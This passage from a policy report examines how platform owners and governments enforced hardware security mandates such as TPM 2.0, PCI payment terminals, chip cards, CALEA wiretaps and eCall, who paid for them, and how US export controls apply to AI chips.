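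Microsoft also planned to require version 2.0 of the TPM from Windows 8.1 onward, but made it optional after hardware makers objected, according to TechRadar's *Hardware vendors can avoid TPM 2.0 for Windows 11 if needed*. Microsoft tried again with Windows 10. From July 28, 2016, every new PC model for the desktop editions of Windows had to include TPM 2.0 and ship with it turned on, according to Microsoft's *TPM recommendations*. Makers could keep building older models without TPM 2.0 until they gave them a major update, such as a new processor. The first eCall rule similarly exempted older car designs, but PC models change faster, so the PC exemption probably stopped mattering sooner.

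TechRadar's *Microsoft has a clever plan to secure Windows 10 devices* reported that Microsoft said it would enforce the rule through its hardware certification program, in which a maker runs Microsoft's test software on its PC and submits the results. The test is easy to run because software can query the TPM for its identity. A maker that refused to include a TPM couldn't market its PC as certified for Windows, which would be a serious handicap for a company like Dell or Lenovo.

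The 2016 rule applied only to companies that sold complete PCs. Many people build their own computers from parts, and Tom's Hardware's *Shut Out of Windows 11* noted that many motherboards on sale in 2021 still had the TPM turned off by default. The TPM also remained optional for most versions of Windows Server 2016 and for a Windows edition used in small devices such as the Raspberry Pi.

### Windows 11 and the PCs already in use

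In October 2021 Microsoft extended the requirement to the operating system. To qualify for Windows 11, a PC needed TPM 2.0, firmware capable of Secure Boot and a processor from an approved list. This moved enforcement from certification, which affects only new models, to installation, which also affects PCs already in use.

TechRadar's *Windows 11 TPM requirements will cause massive headaches for businesses* described an early audit of about 30 million Windows devices by Lansweeper, which makes software for tracking companies' computers. Only 44.4 percent of the workstations qualified for an automatic upgrade to Windows 11. TechRadar also reported that in Lansweeper's 2022 audit, 43 percent of workstations had an unsuitable processor, while 35 percent had no compatible TPM or had it turned off. The processor list therefore excluded more machines than the TPM requirement did, and owners could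 fix some of the TPM failures by changing a setting.

The share of workstations ineligible for Windows 11 fell as companies replaced old machines. *Is Your Business Ready for Windows 11?* (Dochy, 2023) put the share at 32 percent, down from over 42 percent a year earlier. A new edition (Dochy, 2025) reported that 60.1 percent of business PCs ran Windows 11 by September 2025.

Across all PCs, estimates of how many haven't moved to Windows 11 differ widely. Dell's chief operating officer, Jeffrey Clarke, said on an earnings call that about 500 million of the world's 1.5 billion PCs couldn't run Windows 11 and another 500 million could but hadn't upgraded (Dell Technologies, 2025). Clarke was speaking from memory, and Dell gains if people think many PCs need replacing. Eight months later, *Windows 10 still powers 1 in 6 PCs* (Hale, 2026) put Windows 10's share of Windows PCs at 16.9 percent.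 That many upgrades in eight months is unlikely, so the two figures probably count different sets of machines.

Microsoft ended free support for Windows 10 on October 14, 2025. Old PCs kept working but no longer received security fixes unless their owners joined a program of extended updates. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, the updates are free to people who sync their PC settings through a Microsoft account, or available for a single payment of $30. In June 2026 Microsoft added a second free year, so the program now runs until October 12, 2027. James (2026) noted in *Microsoft extends free Windows 10 security updates for a second year* that a memory shortage was raising PC prices at the time.

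Extending Windows 10 security updates weakens the pressure to replace a PC, but Microsoft had good reason to do it. Without security fixes, hundreds of millions of PCs would have been easy targets for attackers, and some of their owners might have switched operating systems. Microsoft had also eased the pressure by letting people manually install Windows 11 on PCs with unapproved processors.

With Microsoft's approval, manufacturers can also ship some systems without an enabled TPM: special-purpose commercial systems, custom orders and PCs with a customized copy of Windows. Digital Trends connected this exception to countries that have their own versions of Windows. Lenovo, for example, supplied a Chinese government edition of Windows 10 that let the government use its own encryption algorithms.

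The requirement doesn't apply to makers that don't need Windows, such as Apple, which has its own operating system, and some small companies that sell PCs with Linux. But Apple builds similar security hardware into its computers, and Google requires a security chip in Chromebooks. Both companies benefit from the feature themselves, so the lack of an outside mandate made little difference.

### Approved payment terminals

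A payment terminal that accepts PINs holds encryption keys, and a thief who opens it may be able to copy customers' PINs. The PCI Security Standards Council, a body founded by the major card networks, therefore publishes tamper-resistance rules called PCI PTS. Since their second version, these rules have required terminals to detect an intrusion and erase their keys.

The PCI Security Standards Council has independent laboratories test each device model and puts those that pass on a public list. According to its *Approved PTS Devices*, the Council only urges merchants to use approved devices and leaves each card network to decide whether to require them. Visa does require them. Its *PIN Entry Device Requirements* (2018) required every newly purchased model to be on the list at the time of purchase.

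The obligation falls on the acquirer, the bank that processes a shop's card payments. If an acquirer or its agent installs an unapproved terminal and thieves use it to steal PINs, the acquirer is liable, and Visa can also fine it for breaking the rules. Visa doesn't need a contract with the terminal maker. A maker that skips the test loses its customers, because shops have little use for a terminal that can't take the main card brands.

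Dishonest or careless sellers can still cause problems. Visa warned that some makers sell the same model in approved and unapproved versions. It told buyers to check the hardware and firmware numbers against the public list and keep a screenshot as evidence.

Approvals expire, usually ten years after the Council published the version of the rules that applied to the device. After that, acquirers and merchants generally can't buy more of that model, but they may be able to keep using the ones they have. Visa also set dates for removing some older terminals from its network. It barred purchases of its earliest approved shop terminals after 2007 and required merchants in most regions to retire them by the end of 2014. In this respect Visa's private rule went further than the EU's public one, which never required carmakers to recall cars for lacking eCall.

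Visa was more lenient with equipment that is expensive to replace. An old cash machine or fuel pump could keep its existing keypad until it was moved. The PCI Security Standards Council has also postponed deadlines. Its *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) moved the expiry of approvals under version 5 of the rules from April 2026 to April 2027, citing shortages of technicians and hardware. Makers couldn't use the extra year to get new models approved under version 5.

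The rule covers terminals on which customers enter a PIN. Terminals for store cards or other closed payment systems don't need Visa's approval unless they also accept Visa PINs.

### Making shops liable for fraud

Card networks used a different method to spread chip readers in the United States. A magnetic stripe holds the same data for every purchase, so anyone who copies it can make a counterfeit card. A chip produces a new code for each purchase, but it helps only if the shop's terminal can read it. American shops had little reason to pay for new terminals because the bank that issued the card normally bore the cost of counterfeits.

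Shops never had to accept chip cards (Visa, 2014), but from October 1, 2015, Visa made whichever side had prevented a chip transaction pay for the resulting counterfeit fraud. If a bank had issued a chip card and a criminal used a copy of its magnetic stripe at a shop without a chip reader, the loss would fall on the shop's acquirer, which could pass it on to the shop. If the bank had never issued a chip card, it would still bear the loss. EMV Connection (2017) named 12 networks with this rule, including Mastercard, American Express and China UnionPay, so a shop couldn't escape it by switching networks.

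Moving liability for fraud requires only a way to assign losses, whereas a sales ban requires an authority that can stop sellers. Card networks could already assign losses because they handled disputes over fraudulent payments. Nobody had to inspect shops, since the transaction record showed whether the card had a chip and whether the terminal had used it.

It also made refusal more expensive for a shop as others installed readers, because criminals look for shops without one. A Visa executive quoted in PYMNTS's *Visa’s Take On The EMV Chargeback Debate* described this pattern in other countries. In the earlier example of a $25 feature, by contrast, each firm that complied made refusal more profitable for the others.

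Suppose a million shops lose $100 million a year to counterfeit cards, or $100 each, and a chip reader costs $200 a year. Even a shop that is liable for all its counterfeit losses saves money by going without one. Now suppose 600,000 shops get readers anyway, perhaps as part of a new checkout system, and criminals move to the other 400,000. Those shops now lose $250 each, so a reader pays for itself. In reality the losses would rise by less, since some criminals would turn to online fraud or give up.

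After the change, chip use in the United States rose quickly but remained far from universal for several years. The figures below count a payment only if both the card and the terminal used a chip.

| Year | Share of US in-person card payments made by chip |
| --- | --- |
| 2015 | 2.0 percent |
| 2016 | 18.6 percent |
| 2017 | 41.2 percent |
| 2018 | 53.5 percent |

The first two figures come from Stewart's *EMV Accounts for More Than Half of Major-Brand U.S. Cards*, and the others from Digital Transactions' *Chip Cards Make Gains, but the U.S. Still Lags*. Western and northern Europe had reached 97.3 percent by 2018. US figures were low partly because only about half of major-brand US cards had chips at the end of 2016. PYMNTS reported that about 75 percent of US storefronts accepted chip cards by March 2019. EMVCo, the standards body for chip cards, reports that chips accounted for 97 percent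 of in-person card payments worldwide in its latest figures, which run to the end of 2025.

Visa's *Chip technology helped reduce counterfeit fraud by 80 percent* (2019) counted only shops that had chip readers. It is good evidence that the readers work, but it doesn't show that total fraud fell by as much, because criminals could move to other shops.

In 2016, the shift made some shops pay for fraud while readers they had already bought sat unused because of a certification backlog. Visa responded by limiting how many fraudulent payments banks could charge back to merchants, and temporarily stopped them from charging back counterfeit payments under $25. Visa gave fuel merchants much more time. It first planned to make them liable in October 2017, later moved the deadline to 2020, and during the pandemic moved it again, to April 2021.

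A shop that rarely sees counterfeit cards may still sensibly decide not to buy a reader. Liability works well when some noncompliance is acceptable and the harm causes a financial loss that someone can trace. Liability would be harder to use for a smuggled AI chip, because the harm might never appear as a loss on anyone's account.

### Cloud companies and Caliptra

Cloud companies buy enough chips to ask suppliers for particular features, such as a root of trust, the circuit that checks a chip's firmware at start-up. If an attacker has altered the firmware, software running later may be unable to detect the change. Chip makers have designed many different roots of trust, and a presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip industry conference, called this variety a "massive drain" on cloud operations.

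In October 2022 AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced a common design called Caliptra, which gives each chip a unique identity and lets the chip sign a record of the firmware it is running. The CHIPS Alliance, an open-source hardware group, publishes the design for any company to use for free and specifies that chip makers should adopt the code without modification. Caliptra covers processors, GPUs and other accelerators for data centers, and version 2.0 adds parts such as hard drives and power supplies.

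After the announcement, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* predicted, based on conversations with a few engineers, that Microsoft and Google would require the design in all computing, networking, and memory or storage controller chips supplied to their data centers. Neither company appears to have published such a rule since, and no supplier has publicly reported losing sales for lack of Caliptra. Purchase contracts are usually confidential, so a requirement could exist without outsiders knowing.

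There is clearer evidence that both companies use or support the design. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture* lists Caliptra as a component of Google's server security, alongside its own Titan chip. Microsoft worked with Google and the storage makers Samsung, Kioxia and Solidigm on a system, included in Caliptra 2.1, that protects the encryption keys in storage drives. A storage maker that helps write a specification probably expects its customers to ask for it, but this is weaker than a condition that every supplier must meet.

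Testing should be fairly cheap if suppliers use the Caliptra code unchanged. Thales, a security company, refers to a Caliptra checklist and evaluation method. A cloud company can also have its servers check a chip's signed record each time the chip starts, in addition to testing it at delivery.

Suppliers have other customers, though. ABI Research lists Amazon's Nitro system and OpenTitan, another open design, as alternatives to Caliptra, and sees room for proprietary designs too. A chip maker that Microsoft and Google turned away could sell to Amazon, or to customers that don't ask for a common root of trust. Huawei would lose little by being turned away, as with US import rules.

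Caliptra could supply the signed identity that location verification needs, but it doesn't establish where a chip is. A cloud company benefits from knowing that its chips run genuine firmware, but it has less reason to pay for a check on whether they are where it says they are.

### What made these requirements effective

Manufacturers were most likely to comply when they had no good substitute for the platform. A PC maker could sell Linux computers, but to far fewer people, and a terminal maker had almost no market outside the card networks. Cloud companies have less power over their suppliers, partly because they depend on them for chips. When AI chips are scarce, a cloud company that refused to buy from Nvidia could lose more business than Nvidia would. Microsoft and Google might have more power over makers of storage drives, because they can buy drives from several companies.

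When a requirement was easy to check, the platform owner or buyer could apply it to every supplier instead of a small sample. Windows can check for a TPM automatically, and a buyer can look up a terminal's model number in a few minutes. Testing a terminal requires a laboratory, but one approval can cover a very large number of units. These tests were easier to rely on than the emissions tests Volkswagen cheated on, because most makers had little to gain from faking the feature.

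The owner also has to gain enough to keep enforcing the rule. Security failures hurt Microsoft's reputation as well as its users, and stolen PINs can make people less willing to use cards. But strict enforcement can also drive customers away. Microsoft dropped its first TPM 2.0 requirement when manufacturers objected, and the card networks gave fuel stations several extra years. A private owner can make such concessions without asking a legislature, so its requirement is likely to last only while the benefits to its business exceed the harm from lost sales and angry partners.

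Relying on a platform owner or large buyer to impose a hardware requirement works less well if the benefit goes mainly to the public, because the company may have little reason of its own to act. Nvidia's requirement that some foreign cloud companies use its tracking software, for example, depends partly on what Nvidia expects governments to do if it doesn't act.

### Does this power shut out rivals?

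A platform owner can present a rule as a security measure and use it to keep competitors out. When Microsoft introduced Secure Boot, Linux users feared that new PCs would refuse to start any operating system without Microsoft's approval. Hispalinux, a Spanish association of Linux users, complained to the European Commission in 2013.

Microsoft's certification rules for Windows 8 required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners turn Secure Boot off, but prohibited this on tablets with Arm processors. Microsoft also signed a small start-up program that lets many versions of Linux run with Secure Boot on. These measures answered much of the complaint for PCs, although Linux developers still depended on a competitor for the signature. With Windows 10, Microsoft let PC manufacturers decide whether owners could turn Secure Boot off.

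Microsoft's TPM requirement is easier to defend than its list of approved processors. An industry group publishes the TPM specification, which is also an international standard, and Microsoft accepts a separate chip, a circuit built into another chip, or firmware running on the main processor. PC makers therefore don't depend on any single TPM supplier. Microsoft alone, however, decides which processors qualify. It also earns a license fee on most new PCs, so it can profit when an old PC doesn't qualify and the owner replaces it. The list may still improve security, but Microsoft's financial interest is a reason to ask for evidence.

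Any company can use the open Caliptra design and attend meetings, but CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) describes a technical committee of AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia that settles major issues by a three-quarters vote. If each has one vote, any three of them can approve a change that a rival chip maker opposes. The rival can copy and alter the code, but that doesn't help if its customers want the official version. Free access keeps the founders from charging competitors for the design but doesn't stop them from choosing features that suit their own chips. A committee seat for smaller chip makers would be a better safeguard.

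## Who paid for the mandated hardware?

A mandate names a firm or person who must comply, but someone else often bears the cost. A television maker that has to add a tuner can raise its prices, and so can a shop that has to buy a new payment terminal. Sometimes the government pays. Who pays affects compliance as well as fairness, because a firm that can't recover its costs has more reason to delay.

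### How much of a cost reaches the buyer?

Pass-through is the share of an added cost that appears in the buyer's price. In a competitive market it depends on two elasticities. The elasticity of demand, εd, is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1 percent. The elasticity of supply, εs, is the percentage by which output rises when makers receive 1 percent more. If a mandate adds the same cost to every unit, then:

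pass-through = εs / (εs + εd)

Suppose a device sells for $100, a required feature adds $10 to its cost, εs is 3 and εd is 1. The formula gives three-quarters, so the price rises by $7.50. Buyers then purchase 7.5 percent fewer devices. Makers keep $2.50 less per device after paying for the feature, so they cut output by three times 2.5 percent, also 7.5 percent. If the price rose by less, makers would cut output by more than buyers cut purchases, and the shortage would push the price up.

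If the elasticities were reversed, buyers would pay only $2.50 of the $10. Williams, Durand and colleagues (2014), in *Cost pass-through*, a report for the UK's Office of Fair Trading, explain that the split is the same whether the law taxes sellers or buyers. By the same logic, making importers rather than shops responsible for a feature needn't change who ends up paying for it.

A monopolist passes on half of an added cost if demand follows a straight line and each unit costs the same to make. Suppose a device costs $100 to make and nobody would pay more than $500 for it. The most profitable price is halfway between these, at $300, and a feature that adds $10 to the cost raises it to $305. The share passed on depends heavily on the shape of demand. If the elasticity of demand is 2 at every price, a monopolist charges twice its cost, so the same feature raises the price by $20.

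Manufacturers can pass the cost of a uniform mandate on to customers more easily than a cost that only one of them bears. In a perfectly competitive market, if only one firm has an extra $10 cost, it can't raise its price at all, because its customers would switch to rivals. When every firm has the same extra cost, customers have no cheaper rival to switch to.

Most markets fall between monopoly and perfect competition. Suppose four firms with equal costs make identical devices, demand follows a straight line, and each firm decides how many devices to make. If all four bear a $10 cost per device, the price rises by $8. If only one firm bears it, the price rises by $2, so that firm loses $8 on each device it still sells and its rivals gain $2 on each of theirs. Williams and colleagues found some evidence that shared costs raise real prices more than costs borne by one firm, but few studies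 have measured the difference, and its size is unclear.

These results apply to costs that a maker incurs on every unit. The cost of designing a feature, or of an annual license, doesn't rise when the maker sells one more device. In the simple models, such a fixed cost reduces profits but doesn't change the price unless it drives some firms out of the market.

### Why did paying for wiretap software not get it switched on?

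The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA) required American telephone companies, or carriers, to be able to carry out authorized wiretaps on their networks. The carriers bought their switches, the computers that connect calls, from manufacturers such as Nortel and Lucent, and depended on them for the wiretap software.

Congress authorized $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment installed by January 1, 1995. If the government didn't pay, the law treated that equipment as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. The amount was a compromise between rough guesses. The industry had predicted a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, and the FBI's director $500 million to $1 billion.

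The FBI bought software licenses from the manufacturers on behalf of all carriers because it expected a volume discount. The manufacturers asked for $734 million and accepted about $447 million. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008) put total spending on licenses at $451.7 million over ten years. The auditors couldn't judge whether this was reasonable because the manufacturers had refused to share enough data on their costs. The reduction from $734 million is weak evidence of a good deal, since the manufacturers had chosen that starting price.

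Carriers could now get the software for free, but they still had to install and activate it. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2004), the software was installed on 39 percent of the older switches in landline networks and 51 percent of the newer ones. The FBI estimated that carriers had activated 10 to 20 percent of it. Elsewhere, the auditors applied the same estimate to all landline switches. If it covers only switches that had the software, the working share of all landline switches was 4 to 8 percent. The estimates for mobile networks were much higher, at 50 percent for older equipment and 90 percent for newer equipment.

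The FBI's lawyers warned in September 2000 that the licenses didn't guarantee working wiretaps, and that Congress would have to provide more money to deploy the software fully.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006) reported that all 1,285 newer switches at five landline carriers complied, but only 1,624 of their 4,135 older ones did. One carrier hadn't made any of its 1,900 older switches compliant. Carriers with unfinished work said they were waiting for the FBI to reimburse them. These are the carriers' own figures, and older switches may also have been harder to modify. Still, the gap within the same companies suggests that it mattered who had to pay for activation.

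Activation may have cost much less than the licenses. In 2005 the FBI agreed to pay two carriers a total of $4.5 million to cover 1,825 older switches, or about $2,500 each. At that price, activating all 11,742 older landline switches in the 2004 audit would have cost about $29 million, less than 7 percent of what the FBI spent on licenses. But another carrier asked for $170 million, which the FBI considered completely unjustified, so the remaining carriers might not have accepted the price in the two agreements. The FBI ended up spending about $7.5 million on deployment and testing, and in 2007 Congress took back $40.3 million of the unspent money.

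Payment was only part of the reason for the delay on landline networks, which the auditors blamed mainly on disputes over technical standards, including a lawsuit over which features the law required. The FCC also repeatedly extended the deadlines. A court could fine a carrier up to $10,000 a day for disobeying an enforcement order, but the FBI never asked for such an order. It couldn't force carriers to modify older equipment without paying them, and the extensions shielded newer equipment from enforcement. By 2006 almost 90 percent of wiretaps were on mobile networks, so the auditors questioned whether the FBI should spend any more on landlines.

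The manufacturers received most of the money for supplying software, whether or not anyone used it, and the carriers lost little by waiting. The FBI could have tied more of its spending to activated switches, though it would still have needed an agreed standard for what the software had to do.

### Replacing Huawei and ZTE equipment

The FCC's refusal to authorize new Huawei and ZTE equipment did not affect equipment that carriers had already installed. Congress had addressed that equipment earlier, in the Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Act of 2019, which created a program to reimburse carriers for removing, replacing and disposing of it. Congress provided $1.9 billion, but the carriers' cost estimates that the FCC considered reasonable totaled $4.98 billion. At first the agency could offer only about 39.5 percent of approved costs (Krishnan, 2026, *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to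 Treasury*).

In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the $3.08 billion that its reimbursement program lacked. According to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026), this raised funding for carriers with two million or fewer customers to 100 percent of their approved cost estimates. The rest went to Level 3 Communications, which had received nothing in the first round, and covered about 30 percent of its estimate.

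The FCC repaid the loan by September 2026, after a radio spectrum auction drew $3.572 billion in winning bids. Wireless companies supplied that money but got spectrum licenses in return. The public bore the cost of the equipment, since the government could have spent the auction money on something else.

By June 2026, carriers had certified that the work was complete for 53 of 126 applications, up from 13 in December 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026). The additional money probably helped a good deal, but it can't explain all of the increase, because most carriers also had a deadline of May 8, 2026. By late May, the FCC had approved about $1.49 billion in claims, 30 percent of the original estimates.

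Carriers still faced practical obstacles even with full funding. In their latest updates, about 35 percent reported trouble getting replacement equipment, 15 percent each cited labor shortages and the weather, and 11 percent reported problems with permits or site access. The FCC gave extensions to most of the carriers that hadn't finished.

The FCC's program pays the companies that do the work, whereas the FBI mostly didn't. Reviewers compare each claim with invoices and a catalog of typical prices, and carriers must certify that they have removed and disposed of everything. A carrier that breaks the rules and doesn't fix the problem must repay all the money it received.

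Disposal is harder to verify than a purchase. Law360's *Utah Broadband Settles FCC Probe Over Lost Huawei Gear* reported that the company couldn't confirm it had properly destroyed its old equipment and agreed to pay $11,000. In May 2026 the FCC proposed a $14,000 fine against Stealth Communications for refusing to let inspectors in.

### What did tuners and eCall cost?

Before the digital tuner mandate, broadcasters gave the lowest forecast of its cost, about $15 per television once tuners were in mass production, and manufacturers gave the highest, $250. In its 2002 Federal Register summary, the FCC expected the cost to be about $200 at first, perhaps more, and to fall substantially as production grew. The forecasts were partly for different years. Both industries also had an interest in the answer, since broadcasters wanted more digital viewers and manufacturers didn't want the mandate.

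Manufacturers haven't published what built-in tuners later cost them, but the price of converter boxes gives a rough idea. These boxes, which let analog televisions receive digital broadcasts, typically sold for $40 to $80 in 2008 and 2009. That price covered a digital tuner and decoder, a case, a power supply and the shop's margin, so the tuner in a new television probably cost the manufacturer less than $40 by then. The broadcasters' forecast looks more accurate in hindsight, although the mandate itself helped lower the cost by increasing production.

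Manufacturers also owed patent royalties. The licensing company MPEG LA charged $5 per receiver for its pool of patents on the digital broadcast standard. A flat royalty doesn't fall as production grows, so it becomes a larger share of a receiver's cost as the parts get cheaper.

Taxpayers helped pay for converter boxes for televisions that were already in homes. The federal government offered each household up to two $40 coupons, and people redeemed more than 30 million of them, worth over $1.2 billion. Buyers of new sets got no such help and probably paid for much of the tuner in the price of the set.

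For eCall, the European Commission forecast in 2011 that a mandate would greatly reduce the cost of equipping a car:

| Approach | Cost per car in the first six years | Cost per car afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No EU action | €800 | €600 |
| Voluntary agreement | €450 | €350 |
| Mandate | €180 | €125 |

These figures exaggerate the savings. The engineering consultancy Atkins pointed out in its *eCall UK 2013 Review and Appraisal* (2014) that the €800 was based on what customers paid for emergency-call systems, many of them bundled with other services, not on what the systems cost carmakers. Atkins made its own estimates, assuming that costs fall by 11.3 percent each time total production doubles. Without a mandate, it expected a system to cost €258 in the first six years. By that estimate, a mandate would save €78 per car in that period, instead of the €620 that the Commission's figures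 imply.

Carmakers told Atkins that €180 was a realistic cost under a mandate. The European Commission later estimated the cost at less than €100 per car. The actual cost remains unclear, because carmakers treat such figures as commercially sensitive and no public accounting seems to exist.

An industry consultancy gave Atkins a cost breakdown for a standalone system. The control unit would cost €80, and the aerial, wiring, switches and SIM card another €65. Manuals, staff training, warranty risk and profit would add €70, for a minimum retail price of €215. The control unit accounts for just over a third of that price, so a forecast based on it alone would be far too low.

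Some owners will also lose the feature they paid for. Transport Analysis (2024), a Swedish government agency, estimated that the emergency-call systems in about 794,000 to 854,000 cars and light trucks in Sweden would stop working after the 2G and 3G networks close. Just over half of these vehicles have systems covered by the EU's eCall rules.

### License fees and royalties

DVD copy protection cost small manufacturers more per player than large ones. The DVD Copy Control Association charged a flat $15,500 a year for each product category, which came to less than two cents per player for a company that made a million players and $3.10 for one that made 5,000. The smaller company couldn't easily recover this cost by charging more than its larger rivals.

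Leaving out copy protection would have saved Chinese manufacturers almost nothing. The patents on the DVD format cost them far more. Under agreements reached in 2002, they were to pay $5 per exported player to the 3C patent pool and $4 to the 6C pool, which together came to 18 percent of the price of a $50 player. These royalties help explain why Chinese companies put so much effort into a rival disc format.

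The licensor of HDMI, the standard connection between players and televisions, has used its fees to encourage copy protection. Large manufacturers paid $10,000 a year plus 15 cents per device. The royalty fell to 5 cents if they promoted the HDMI logo, and to 4 cents if they also included HDCP, the copy protection for video cables. The last discount was worth only $100,000 on ten million televisions, so access to protected films must have been a much stronger reason to include HDCP.

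The Audio Home Recording Act also made manufacturers and importers pay royalties to copyright owners and performers. On each digital audio recorder, they owed 2 percent of the price at which they first sold it, with a minimum of $1 and a normal maximum of $8. They owed $6 on a recorder they sold for $300. On blank discs and tapes, they owed 3 percent. Because the Rio music player fell outside the act's definition of a recorder, its maker avoided both the royalty and the cost of copy control.

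### Costs for shops and PC owners

When card networks made American shops liable for some counterfeit fraud, the shops had to pay for chip readers or accept the risk. The research firm Javelin estimated that new terminals would cost about $6.75 billion, or roughly $450 for each of 15 million terminals, and that banks would spend another $1.4 billion on cards. The National Retail Federation, which represents shops, estimated that they would pay about $30 billion, or $2,000 per terminal, including software and installation. Retailers had a reason to choose a high figure because they were in a dispute with the card networks, but a terminal's purchase price clearly left out much of the work.

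Shops could try to recover this money by raising prices. But a shop that installed readers early had a cost that some competitors didn't yet have, which made it harder to pass on and gave shops another reason to wait.

The security chip that Windows 11 requires adds at most a few dollars to the cost of a new PC, and nothing when the processor already includes the function. But someone whose current PC doesn't qualify for Windows 11 may have to buy a new computer. If they replace a $600 PC after four years when it would have lasted six, they lose a third of its working life, worth about $200. If 100 million people did the same, they would lose about $20 billion in total.

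Owners can postpone that cost by getting extended security updates for Windows 10. Consumers pay little or nothing for these. Businesses can buy them for up to three years, at $61 per PC for the first year, and the price doubles each year after that. All three years cost $427 per PC, which is enough to buy a basic replacement.

| Requirement | Who paid | Amount | Effect on compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
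| Wiretap capability in older switches | Taxpayers, mostly through payments to manufacturers | $451.7 million for licenses; $7.5 million for deployment and testing | Software became available, but carriers were slow to activate it |
| Removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment | Taxpayers, through payments to carriers | $4.98 billion in approved estimates | 53 of 126 applications complete by June 2026 |
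| Digital tuners | Makers, then probably buyers; taxpayers helped with older sets | Probably under $40 per new set by 2009; $40 per coupon | Nearly universal in new televisions |
| eCall | Carmakers, then probably buyers | Forecasts from under €100 to €180 per car | Universal in new designs, but some older designs stayed exempt |
| DVD copy protection | Manufacturers | $15,500 a year per product category | High among licensed makers |
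| Digital audio recorder royalty | Manufacturers and importers | 2 percent, normally $1 to $8 per recorder | Buyers moved to devices outside the law |
| Chip card readers | Shops | About $450 to $2,000 per terminal | Gradual, with long delays at fuel pumps |
| Security chip for Windows 11 | PC makers and owners | A few dollars in a new PC; up to the price of a new one for owners of old PCs | Quick in new PCs, slow among old ones |

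### Who would pay for location checks on AI chips?

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that signal-based location checks would cost up to $1 million for firmware and up to $12.5 million a year for servers. These costs are mostly fixed. For a vendor that sells two million chips a year, the servers would cost at most $6.25 per chip, or about 0.02 percent of a $30,000 price. A vendor that sells 20,000 chips a year would pay up to $625 per chip, or about 2 percent, so small vendors would have good reason to share servers. Because the server cost is fixed, it would probably reduce vendors' profits more than it raised their prices.

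Features that need extra hardware would raise the production cost of every chip. Nvidia could afford this more easily than most manufacturers, since its gross margin has been above 70 percent in recent years. On a $30,000 chip, that leaves more than $21,000 after production costs, so a $100 security component would hardly affect whether the chip was worth selling.

But who pays depends partly on whether production can expand, not only on the vendor's margin. If factories are already making all the chips they can, the price depends on what buyers will pay, so the vendor bears nearly all of the $100. If production can expand and the vendor behaves like the monopolist with straight-line demand, buyers pay $50. A cloud company that passes on half of its added cost would then charge its customers $25. Google develops its in-house chips with Broadcom, which supplies them at a profit, so the two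 companies would probably share the added cost. Google might recover some of its part through cloud prices.

The companies that operate the chips would also have to install the firmware, keep the chips in contact with the servers and investigate failed checks. Avellar and Grunewald's figures cover only the firmware and the servers. If a government paid vendors to develop the firmware, as the FBI paid switch manufacturers, operators would still have to do this work at their own expense.

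## Would export controls bind every AI chip vendor?

The United States already has a market-access condition for AI chips. Its export controls require companies to get a Commerce Department license before sending sufficiently powerful chips to certain countries. Unlike import certification, these controls apply to chips leaving the country, and they also cover some chips that foreign companies make and trade entirely abroad.

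The Chip Security Act would build on this system by requiring a way to check whether exported chips have ended up in China or another forbidden destination. It would apply to Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, but only once they leave the United States, and it would do almost nothing about Chinese chips in China.

### Which chips need a license?

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, sorts controlled products into numbered categories. Category 3A090 covers AI chips, and 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. A chip falls into 3A090 because of its performance, no matter who designed it.

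The main measure, total processing performance, multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each number it works on. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. A second measure, performance density, divides this score by the chip's area in square millimeters. This lets the controls cover small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system.

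In October 2023 the Commerce Department set these thresholds:

| Category | Total processing performance | Performance density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

Nvidia then designed the H20 for Chinese customers. It scored 2,368, with a density of about 2.9, so it fell just below both 3A090.b thresholds. In April 2025 the government imposed a separate license requirement on the H20, AMD's similar MI308 and equivalent chips. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of up to $5.5 billion and AMD expected up to about $800 million. Because the requirement applied to both companies, neither could simply take over the other's Chinese customers.

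The thresholds also cover in-house chips. Google's Ironwood TPU can perform 4,614 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of about 36,900. An export doesn't have to be a sale, so the rules can apply when Google ships TPUs from the United States to its own data center abroad.

Export licenses are less predictable than type approval. A carmaker can expect approval if its design meets the published rules, but whether an exporter gets a license often depends on current policy. In January 2026 the Commerce Department moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, as Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* reported. The new policy covered chips with a performance score below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, and it required testing by an independent American laboratory. President Trump had announced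 that the government would take a 25 percent fee on the sales.

Because of this discretion, exporters have no presumption of approval. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) therefore doesn't count a new license condition as a mandate under the law that requires the office to report the cost of federal mandates.

### How far does US jurisdiction reach?

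TSMC makes most advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and many of them never enter the United States. The United States can still control some of them through the foreign direct product rule. The rule can apply if a chip is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if essential equipment in the factory that made it is such a product. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or software, so most AI chips meet this part of the rule. A French company that designs a chip and has TSMC make it could therefore need a US license to sell it in China.

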